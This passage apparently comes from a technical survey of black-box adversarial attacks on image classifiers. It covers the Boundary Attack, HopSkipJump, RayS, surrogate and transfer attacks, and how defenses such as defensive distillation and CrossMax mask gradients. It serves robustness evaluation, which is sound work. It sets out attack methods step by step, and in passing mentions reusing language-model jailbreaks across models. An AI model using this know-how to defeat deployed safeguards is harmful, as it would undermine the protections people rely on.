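Noise affects the two families differently. Suppose each returned score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A difference quotient divides the error by the width of the probe, so the estimated slope is off by about 0.7 with δ = 0.01 and by about 70 with ZOO's h = 0.0001. Averaging reduces the error only with the square root of the number of queries, so ZOO would need 10,000 times as many queries to match the accuracy of the larger probe. The Square Attack compares each new margin with the lowest so far, which may be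 low only because of noise. When it is, the attack rejects changes that would have helped.

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes defending against both families by adding noise to the input of each query, which makes the returned scores vary. Randomness doesn't always stop an attack, because one that needs only a few large improvements can tolerate a good deal of noise. In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023), the Square Attack reduced two CIFAR-10 networks to 0% accuracy in about 20 queries each, although the defense randomized their output scores.

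Other defenses deliberately mislead the attacker. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes a defense that slightly changes the output scores so that an attacker who follows them moves in the wrong direction. In the example above, the attacker might see the margin rise when it actually falls from 0.32 to 0.23, and the Square Attack would then discard a useful square. The defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, described in the previous section, uses the same principle and requires no retraining.

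*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) distinguishes the true margin from the one the attacker observes. Some defenses alter the input before the model classifies it, which may change some predictions. Others alter the scores afterward, and can do so without changing any prediction. Every adversarial example for the original model then still works and is only harder to find. An evaluator with access to the model can get around this kind of defense by reading the scores before they are altered.

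## Attacks that see only the final decision

A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, so a defense that distorts or saturates a model's scores without changing its predictions does not affect the attack. If the attack makes the same random choices with and without the defense, it gets the same labels and finds the same adversarial example.

Close to a correctly classified image, every small change returns the same label, so the attacker can't tell a good direction from a bad one. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip them. Decision-based attacks therefore start far from the original image, at a point the model already misclassifies, and move toward the original.

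### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they describe as the first effective attack of this kind on large image networks. It works as follows:

1. Draw images of random noise until the classifier gives one a label other than the correct one. (To get a particular wrong class, start from an image of that class.)
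2. Take a random step sideways, adjusted so that the distance to the original image stays the same, and query the model.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a short step straight toward the original and query again.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. If either query returns the correct label, go back to the previous image.
5. Adjust both step sizes and repeat until the inward step has shrunk to almost nothing.

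The sideways step lets the attack slide along the boundary to places closer to the original. Near a straight boundary, about half of random sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack lengthens the step if the rate is near 50% or higher, and shortens it if the rate is much lower, which means the boundary curves too much over that distance. It also shortens the inward step when too few succeed and lengthens it when too many do.

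A two-pixel image illustrates the attack's path. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the classifier is wrong wherever the first coordinate is 3 or more. The nearest adversarial example is then (3, 0), at a distance of 3. The attack starts at (6, 8), at a distance of 10. In two dimensions, a sideways step can only go clockwise or counterclockwise around a circle. In this example, each sideways step turns by about 16 degrees, and each inward step covers 20% of the remaining distance.

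| Step | Sideways to | Inward to | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 6) | (6.4, 4.8) | Keep | 8 |
| 2 | (4.8, 6.4) | (3.84, 5.12) | Keep | 6.4 |
| 3 | (2.25, 5.99) | not tried | Label correct, go back | 6.4 |
| 4 | (5.12, 3.84) | (4.10, 3.07) | Keep | 5.12 |
| 5 | (4.79, 1.80) | (3.83, 1.44) | Keep | 4.10 |
| 6 | (4.08, 0.31) | (3.27, 0.25) | Keep | 3.28 |

Another 20% step would leave a distance of 2.62, where no adversarial example exists, so inward steps fail until the attack shortens them. With shorter steps, it approaches (3, 0). A straight path from (6, 8) toward the original would have stopped at (3, 4), at a distance of 5.

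Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with FGSM and two stronger gradient attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack. The table gives the median squared perturbation per input value, so lower values are better for the attacker.

| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁸) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁸) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
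| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 19 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 57 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 29 | 10 | 6.5 |

The Boundary Attack found the smallest perturbations on CIFAR-10. On the other four networks, its perturbations were at most 28% larger than those of the best gradient attack, once the squared figures are converted to distances. But it needed far more computation. On ResNet-50, it made about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes and the Carlini & Wagner attack needed about 16,000 of each. An attacker who only wants a change too small to see can stop much earlier.

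The attack also worked on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. Clarifai returns confidence scores, but Brendel and colleagues gave the attack only the predicted name. Most of the perturbations were much larger than those for the ImageNet networks, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

### How defensive distillation hid its gradients

Defensive distillation is the best-known defense that the Boundary Attack broke. Papernot, McDaniel and other colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores z into probabilities, by adding a temperature T:

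$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. The second network classifies new images at temperature 1. With this defense, the success rate of a gradient attack that changes a few pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

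The change in temperature caused the drop. A network trained at T = 100 learns to produce raw scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by T. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the raw scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's raw score is 200 higher. At T = 100 the lead becomes 2, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. At T = 1 the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0 for the runner-up and 1 for the correct class. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each raw score is the class's probability minus its target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the other). Both slopes are therefore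 exactly zero, and so is the gradient for every pixel.

The original paper contained evidence of this. On 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and his coauthors took this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to changes in its input. They also noted that lowering the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the defense can't affect an attack that reads only the label.

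Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by the training temperature T again before computing the gradient. With two other small changes, the attack made the network classify 96.4% of digits as a chosen wrong class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reached 100% with stronger attacks and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between T and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find. But FGSM still failed after dividing by T, and they could not explain why.

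The Boundary Attack worked on distilled networks without any such repair. Its median squared perturbation was 3.6 × 10⁻³ on an ordinary MNIST network and 4.2 × 10⁻³ on a distilled one, where FGSM failed. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the median from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of about 50% in distance. Some of that increase is probably real, because Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack also needed a larger average perturbation on their distilled CIFAR-10 network (0.60, up from 0.33). Distillation may therefore have moved the decision boundary slightly, but far too little to explain the original success rates.

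### A "biologically inspired" defense

Saturation can also occur inside a network. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) proposed a training penalty that pushes each neuron's output into the flat parts of its response curve. A sigmoid neuron's output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, which is flat at both ends.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained a small network of this kind on images. More than 98% of its gradient values were exactly zero, and the rest were 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of images, the whole gradient was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged, which counted as a failed attack. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

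They then made the sigmoid curves less steep, which barely changed the neurons' outputs but made the gradient usable. They computed FGSM's perturbation on this softened network and applied it to the original one. The original network's accuracy was 96.6% under plain FGSM but 1.7% under this attack. On a version with ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, a similar fix at the last layer cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

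This was a repaired gradient attack, so it doesn't directly test whether a label-only attack would have worked. Brendel and Bethge also lacked the original code and could not rule out differences between their network and the published one. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021), which builds on the defense, nevertheless accepts that restoring the gradients was enough to break it.

### Estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

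The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed step, because it discards the step and draws another at random. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their attack, HopSkipJump, places the image on the decision boundary, tries many small random changes and records whether each gives a wrong label. Let φ be +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a correct one. With B random directions u of length 1 and a small probe size δ, the estimate is

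$$\widetilde{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

The attack keeps the directions that lead to a wrong label, reverses the others, and averages them all. The average therefore points into the region of wrong labels, roughly perpendicular to the boundary.

In the earlier two-pixel classifier, the image is now on the boundary at (3, 1). Steps along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) lead to wrong labels. Steps along (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8) lead to correct ones, so the attack reverses them to (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) before averaging. The average of the four directions is (0.7, 0.1), about 8 degrees from the true direction, (1, 0).

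In each round, the attack first runs a binary search between the current image and the original to find the boundary where the label changes. It then estimates which direction to move in, using 100 random directions in the first round and more in later rounds. Finally, it steps in the estimated direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and starts the next round from there.

The estimate is good only near the boundary, because further away nearly all the answers are the same and the average is mostly noise. Since the binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, the attack subtracts the average answer from each φ to reduce this noise. Saturated scores don't interfere with the estimate, because the two leading classes are nearly tied at the boundary.

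Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested HopSkipJump on several MNIST defenses. On a distilled network, it found adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 for 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. They also built a classifier with no gradient, which turns every pixel black or white and passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. With the black-white cutoff at half brightness, HopSkipJump succeeded on 99% of images within an ℓ2 distance of 3, using 25,000 queries. After the same number of queries, the Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5.

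On an adversarially trained network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for an iterative gradient attack. A gap this small doesn't suggest masking. The HopSkipJump paper concludes that masked gradients, randomness and missing gradients do not prevent the attack from working. However, one defense classified each image by a majority vote over random points around it, which made answers near the boundary unreliable, and the attack converged steadily only with a coarser binary search.

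### RayS and falsely robust models

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020), short for Ray Searching attack, searches for a good direction without estimating a gradient. It considers only directions that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down. (The Square Attack also works at the limits of the allowed change.) For each direction, RayS looks for the smallest change per pixel that gives a wrong label, called the radius.

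RayS begins with a direction that raises every pixel. It then reverses the signs in one block of the image and queries the model once at the smallest radius found so far. If the label is still correct, the attack drops the new direction because the query hasn't shown it to be better. Otherwise it finds the new radius by binary search and keeps the direction if the radius is smaller. The blocks start large and get smaller, and the attack succeeds when the radius falls to ε.

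Suppose a two-pixel classifier is wrong wherever 2a − b ≥ 6, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. If RayS starts by raising both pixels equally, it reaches the first error at a radius of 6. It then reverses the first sign and checks (−6, 6), where the label is correct, so it drops that direction. Next it reverses the second sign instead and checks (6, −6), where the label is wrong, and a binary search along that direction reduces the radius to 2.

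Chen and Gu proposed RayS as a check for "falsely robust" models, which appear robust under the usual attacks but are not. They tested five CIFAR-10 defenses at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 images, with up to 40,000 queries per image. All five defenses train on adversarial examples but generate them differently. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Margin PGD" is PGD with a margin loss instead of cross-entropy.

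| Defense | PGD | Margin PGD | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 57.3 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 46.9 |

On the networks trained with adversarial training and TRADES, RayS came within a few points of the gradient attacks but didn't beat them. On the other three networks, it left accuracy 18 to 28 points lower than PGD did. Those three had seemed more robust than the first two under PGD, but were less robust under RayS.

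Chen and Gu give a partial explanation based on the loss functions. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 50% on two altered images, cross-entropy is the same for both. But if it gives a single wrong class 45% on the first image and spreads the remainder over nine classes on the second, the first is much closer to being misclassified. RayS avoids this problem by comparing distances to the decision boundary. The Feature Scattering results fit the explanation, since changing only PGD's loss lowered accuracy by more than 15 points. But the margin loss helped much less on Adversarial Interpolation.

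RayS misses some adversarial examples too. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Gomes's Adversarial Interpolation network to 39%, about 8 points lower than RayS did at nearly the same perturbation limit.

### The cost of one bit per query

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so decision-based attacks need many queries. Finding a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes about ten queries by binary search, for one direction. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, save queries by testing two directions at the same radius. If only one gives a wrong label, it is the better direction, and the attack doesn't need either exact radius. They report that this takes about four queries per pair on average. (An attacker who learns only whether a language model refused a request has equally little to go on.)

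With a small query budget, even an undefended network can look robust. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attacked an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 and measured the median ℓ∞ distance of the adversarial examples:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

At a perturbation limit of 0.031, both attacks fail on more than half the images with 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack still fails on more than half with 5,000, partly because it minimizes ℓ2 distance. An evaluator who stopped there would report over 50% robust accuracy for a network with no defense.

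More queries don't always solve this. In Chen and Gu's tests, HopSkipJump left the adversarially trained network with 76.8% accuracy after 40,000 queries, 26 points more than PGD did. Sign-OPT, another decision-based attack designed for ℓ2 distance, left it with 85.1%, close to its 87.4% accuracy on unaltered images. HopSkipJump also did worse than PGD against Sensible Adversarial Training, so an evaluator who compared only these two attacks would have found no sign that the defense was weaker than it appeared under PGD, even though RayS cut its accuracy to 42.5%.

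Results for the same attack can also differ between papers. Chen and Gu report that HopSkipJump, with 10,000 queries and a limit of 0.05, succeeded on only 19.9% of images on an ordinary ResNet-50. The table above gives a median of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, which implies that the attack succeeded on more than half of the images within the same limit. The two papers used different test images, but that may not explain the whole gap.

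It helps to check whether the attack was still improving when it stopped. In Chen and Gu's tests, RayS leveled off after about 10,000 iterations on all five defended networks. HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet even after 25,000 queries, so a larger budget would probably have reduced its distances further.

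## Attacks carried over from another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example using the weights and gradients of a surrogate model, then tries it on the target, so the attack needs almost no queries to the target. The attack doesn't use the target's gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. It works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Attackers also take jailbreaks found on one language model and try them on others.

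### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

An attacker who has no suitable surrogate can train one. Papernot and colleagues did this using only the labels that the target returned:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a surrogate on the labeled images.
3. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel a small step, in a direction taken from the surrogate's gradient.
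4. Query the target for the labels of the new images, add them to the set, and return to step 2.

In step 3, the new image is

$$x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x F_{o(x)}(x)\right)$$

where o(x) is the label that the target gave x, F is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ is 0.1. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes, so the target's labels for them help the surrogate learn where the decision boundary is. When Papernot and colleagues chose the new images with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

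The set doubles in every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The first target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained on 50,000 images. Papernot and colleagues started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad and got a surrogate with 67% accuracy, far below the target's 95%. The target still misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples built on this surrogate at ε = 0.3. When they started from 150 images from the standard test set instead, it misclassified 84.24%. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of examples built on logistic regression surrogates, which are much simpler and took only 800 queries each.

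The attack uses the surrogate's gradient, so the target doesn't need one. After nine rounds, surrogates matched about 82% of the labels of a nearest-neighbor classifier and 63% of those of a decision tree. The method also worked against defensive distillation. FGSM failed when Papernot and colleagues computed it on the distilled network, but examples from a surrogate worked at every distillation temperature they tried. The surrogate had usable gradients because it had learned the distilled network's labels without its saturated scores.

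### What makes an example transfer

If the target's loss is close to a straight slope over the distance ε, a small change δ raises it by approximately

$$L_T(x+\delta) - L_T(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_x L_T(x)$$

Suppose the loss on a two-pixel image has slopes of 2 and −1 for the target and 3 and 1 for the surrogate, and the target's slopes stay constant within the limit of ε per pixel. FGSM on the surrogate raises both pixels by ε, which raises the target's loss by 2ε − ε = ε. FGSM on the target raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which raises the loss by 3ε, the most any change within the limit can achieve. So if a single surrogate step raises the target's loss more than the target's own step does, the target's slopes at the image are a poor guide to its loss at distance ε.

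*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies three factors that affect whether an attack transfers, which are how vulnerable the target is, how well the surrogate aligns with it, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. An attack on a complex surrogate can end at a local peak in the loss that other models don't share. The paper illustrates this with an adversarial example that fails even against the same type of classifier trained on different data. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) likewise argues that a smoother surrogate has fewer such peaks within the perturbation limit.

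Adversarial examples transfer better when the surrogate's architecture is similar to the target's. When Papernot and colleagues gave the surrogate the same design as the target, 75.74% of examples transferred at ε = 0.4, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other designs. The surrogate's accuracy matters less. On traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy.

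Using several surrogates at once should also help, because an example that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one, but the evidence is mixed. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) combined three ImageNet networks, and the resulting attack was no stronger than those from the individual networks.

More recent attacks transfer well between undefended networks but poorly to robust ones. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. LGV, which collects variants of one surrogate by training it further, changed an undefended ResNet-50's prediction on 90% of images. BASES, which combines ten surrogates and adjusts their weights using the target's answers, reached 81%. TREMBA, which also uses both surrogates and queries, reached 90%. The table gives success rates in percent on two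 robust networks. One of them, Swin-L, was at the top of RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Attack | Access to the target | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | None | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| BASES | Queries | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| TREMBA | Queries | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| Square Attack | Queries | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| AutoAttack | Weights and gradients | 43.84 | 25.98 |

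Attacks with more access to the model did better, so there is no sign of gradient masking here. But LGV changed the ResNet-50's prediction on only 3% of images, while AutoAttack changed it on 44%, so an evaluator who ran only LGV would greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

Part of the problem was that all the surrogates were undefended. When Djilani and colleagues added robust surrogates, the success rate of BASES on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, and that of GHOST, another transfer attack, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. But on the undefended ResNet-50, a robust surrogate cut GHOST's success rate from 49% to 18%. A surrogate should therefore resemble the target in its training as well as its architecture.

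These results weaken a common argument for defenses. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) notes that many researchers have used the surrogate attack of Papernot and colleagues to show that their defense is robust to black-box attacks. But a surrogate whose training starts from 150 images and includes no adversarial examples may approximate a defended network poorly.

### Ensemble Adversarial Training

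A successful transfer is much more informative. Tramèr and colleagues studied networks trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack, a version of FGSM that moves the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They compared each network's error rate under its own single-step attack with its error rate on examples from an undefended network, Inception v4. The perturbation limit was ε = 16/256, and the table gives error rates in percent.

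| Network | Clean images | Attack on its own gradients | Examples from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 |

Attacks using a network's own gradients did more damage than transferred examples to the undefended networks, as expected, but less damage to the adversarially trained ones. The trained Inception v3 lost less than 5 points of accuracy to the attack on its own gradients and 14 to transferred examples. The gap was larger on handwritten digits, where the first version of the paper reports that the trained network misclassified 3.6% of examples made from its own gradients and 18.2% of those made from another network.

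The cause was the training method. It lowers the loss at the point x_FGSM that the single-step attack produces, and there are two ways to make that loss small. The network can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within ε. Or its loss surface can change so that the attack produces weak examples:

$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x')$$

Several measurements support the second explanation. Examples built on the trained Inception v3 were also weaker against other networks, causing 31.1% errors on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples built on the undefended version. The single-step attack reached 19% of the highest loss an iterative attack could find on the undefended network, but only 7% on the trained one. The gradients were larger on average after training (0.17, up from 0.10), so they hadn't vanished.

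The loss curved sharply close to each image. In plots by Tramèr and colleagues, it rose steeply for a very short distance along the network's own gradient, then changed little. Along another network's gradient, the loss rose slowly at first, but that direction led to an adversarial example. On images of digits, the network's gradient often traced the digit itself. When Tramèr and colleagues set ε to 1, so that the gradient pattern replaced the whole image, the network still classified 43% of the resulting images correctly.

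A function of one variable shows how this curvature misleads a single-step attack. Let d be the change to one pixel, with a limit of 0.1 in either direction, and let the change in loss be

$$L(d) = 2d - 0.05\sin(100d)$$

The target's loss rises from −0.227 at d = −0.1 to 0.227 at d = 0.1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. But the slope at d = 0 is 2 − 5 = −3, so FGSM lowers the pixel. The loss is 0.022 higher at d = −0.01 than at d = 0, but by d = −0.1 it has dropped to 0.227 below its starting value. A surrogate without the ripple has a slope of 2, so FGSM on the surrogate raises the pixel by 0.1. The same change raises the target's loss by 0.227.

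A small random step before computing the gradient also fixes the problem. At d = 0.03 or d = −0.03, the slope is about 7, so the rest of the step goes in the right direction. Tramèr and colleagues added such a random step to the single-step attack, keeping the total change within ε. The error rate of the trained Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random start gave 58.3%. The transferred examples had shown that the first attack was weak, but a white-box attacker could cause far more errors than those examples did.

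The paper's defense, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples from other, fixed networks to the training data, so the network being trained can't make those examples weaker. After training with examples from three other networks, Inception v3 misclassified 43.3% of images under a single-step attack using its own gradients and 33.4% under the worst of 20 transferred attacks, so the attack using its own gradients was again stronger. The defense was still vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks. The most robust network kept 73% accuracy under the transfer attacks of 2017, but Tramèr and colleagues report in a 2020 note that a newer transfer attack cut this to 22%.

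### Removing the suspect part

If the surrogate is a separate network, a failed transfer can mean that the target is robust or that the surrogate was a poor match. An evaluator who has the defense's code can make a better surrogate by copying the defended model and removing the part that may be masking its gradients, so that the two models share all their other weights.

Transferring an attack from a stripped model, in which a step without a usable gradient has been replaced, is closely related to Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), an attack by Athalye and colleagues. BPDA replaces the step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient, while the transfer attack also replaces it when running the model forward. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step in both directions failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective than BPDA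 against thermometer encoding.

The rounding classifier from earlier sections shows one reason a transfer attack can fail where BPDA succeeds. Suppose the classifier rounds to the nearest tenth instead of rounding down, the input is 0.52 and ε is 0.1. The surrogate, which is the same classifier without rounding, switches to class B below 0.5, but the real classifier switches below 0.45. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate might stop at 0.49, which the real classifier rounds to 0.5 and keeps in class A. BPDA would continue past that point because it checks the real classifier at each step. A transfer attack also succeeds if it continues to the limit, 0.42, after fooling the surrogate.

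*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) found a similar problem in published evaluations. The defenses it studied take a static network and run an extra optimization on each image at test time. Some of the original evaluations used AutoAttack to build adversarial examples on the static network, then transferred them to the full defense. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. On a robust static network the attack usually fails, so most of the images in these tests were unperturbed.

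Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD instead and kept the altered images with the highest loss, including those the static network still classified correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Defense | What it does at test time | Static network alone | Full defense, AutoAttack examples | Full defense, Auto-PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solves a differential equation on the network's features | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
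| Mao and colleagues (2021) | Adjusts the image to fit a second, self-supervised task | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| HD | Adjusts the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 63.0 | – | 65.9 |
| Anti-adversary | Adjusts the image to make the current prediction more confident | 63.7 | – | 63.7 |

SODEF seemed to add 7 points to the static network's accuracy when tested on AutoAttack's examples, but slightly lowered it when tested on Auto-PGD's. The anti-adversary defense is the simplest case. It raises the confidence of whichever class the static network ranks first, which doesn't change the prediction, so every adversarial example for the static network should also work on the full defense, apart from rare numerical errors. Its inventors had reported 79.2% accuracy from tests that did not include transfer attacks.

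For the other two defenses in the table, accuracy on the transferred examples was 3 to 4.5 points higher than the static network's. For AID-purifier, which adjusts images until a detector considers them clean, the gap was almost 7 points (56.0% against 49.3%). Such gaps could reflect a real gain or a loose bound, and transfer attacks alone can't distinguish the two. In all three cases the bound was loose, since attacks on the full defenses reduced accuracy further.

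### The attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 evaluation used a stripped surrogate to show that a much-discussed defense was masking its gradients. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that makes several copies of each image at different resolutions and adds random noise to them. Small classifiers attached to many layers of one network each score all the classes, and a step called CrossMax combines their scores:

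1. In each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores, so that the leading class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, return the third-highest of the resulting scores.

Suppose five layers give a class scores of 0, −0.5, −1, −3 and −4 after the first two steps. CrossMax returns the middle score, −1. If an attacker lowers the fourth score from −3 to −3.5, the result is still −1, although the average of the five drops by 0.1. A gradient attack therefore gets no signal from progress on most of the layers.

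The defense seemed credible because it had high accuracy under AutoAttack and because attacks that started from a blank image produced pictures resembling the chosen class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented these interpretable attacks as a side effect of robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, point out that many robust models have interpretable gradients, but that such gradients don't guarantee robustness. When they plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they turned off the defense's randomness. The original attack also did badly on a unit test for attacks.

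They first attacked a version of the defense that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, and its accuracy dropped reliably. Either CrossMax had been providing the robustness, or it had been hiding adversarial examples. They then tried the same examples on the full defense. Most should have failed there if CrossMax had been providing the robustness, but many worked.

To deal with the random noise, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard name for averaging gradients over many random draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to build examples that fool a classifier from many angles and viewpoints. If t is a random transformation of the image, the attacker follows the gradient of the average loss, which n draws approximate:

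$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

The table shows accuracy in percent at ε = 8/255 as Zhang and colleagues added improvements one at a time. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
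| Adding transfer from the model without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Adding EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Adding further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

On CIFAR-10, transfer lowered accuracy by 21 points, more than any other improvement. Further tuning, which used more steps, up to 100 random draws per step, and a margin loss, lowered it by another 16 points. The improvements build on each other, so their effects might differ if they were added in another order. The figures come from 100 test images, so small differences are uncertain, but the drop from 61.8% to 11.3% is not. A separate attack based on Auto-PGD, also with transfer and EOT, lowered accuracy to 13.8%.

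### An error in the perturbation limit

These are corrected figures. In the first version of the report, four of the seven researchers claimed to reduce the defense's accuracy to nearly zero, but their attack exceeded the perturbation limit. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, and measured the limit of 8/255 from that starting point instead of from the original image, so the permitted change grew with every round.

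Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, discovered the error when he tried to reproduce the attack. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), he measured perturbations of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds they could reach 160/255, or 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe the perturbations as ten times too large, which is close to an example of Fort's at 83/255. The largest perturbations exceed ε = 0.5, the size at which an attacker can turn any picture gray, so the original result is not evidence for or against the defense.

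For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished adversarial examples to disk and evaluated them with a separate script. The main conclusion did not change, since 11.3% is still far below 61.8%.

Fort maintains that the defense has some robustness. He reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger model than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked, under his own attack with the limit enforced. This doesn't contradict their 13.8%, because the models differ and his figure is only an upper bound. He also argues that some of the successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible classes. The model had classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and most of the audience chose the same classes as the model. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang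 and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

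## When the test gives the wrong answer

A defense can mask its gradients and also defeat the gradient-free attacks that should reveal the masking. Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks then both fail on a model that is still easy to fool, and the model scores high even against AutoAttack, which combines them. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa built such a defense from ordinary parts.

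### A front end and a random ensemble

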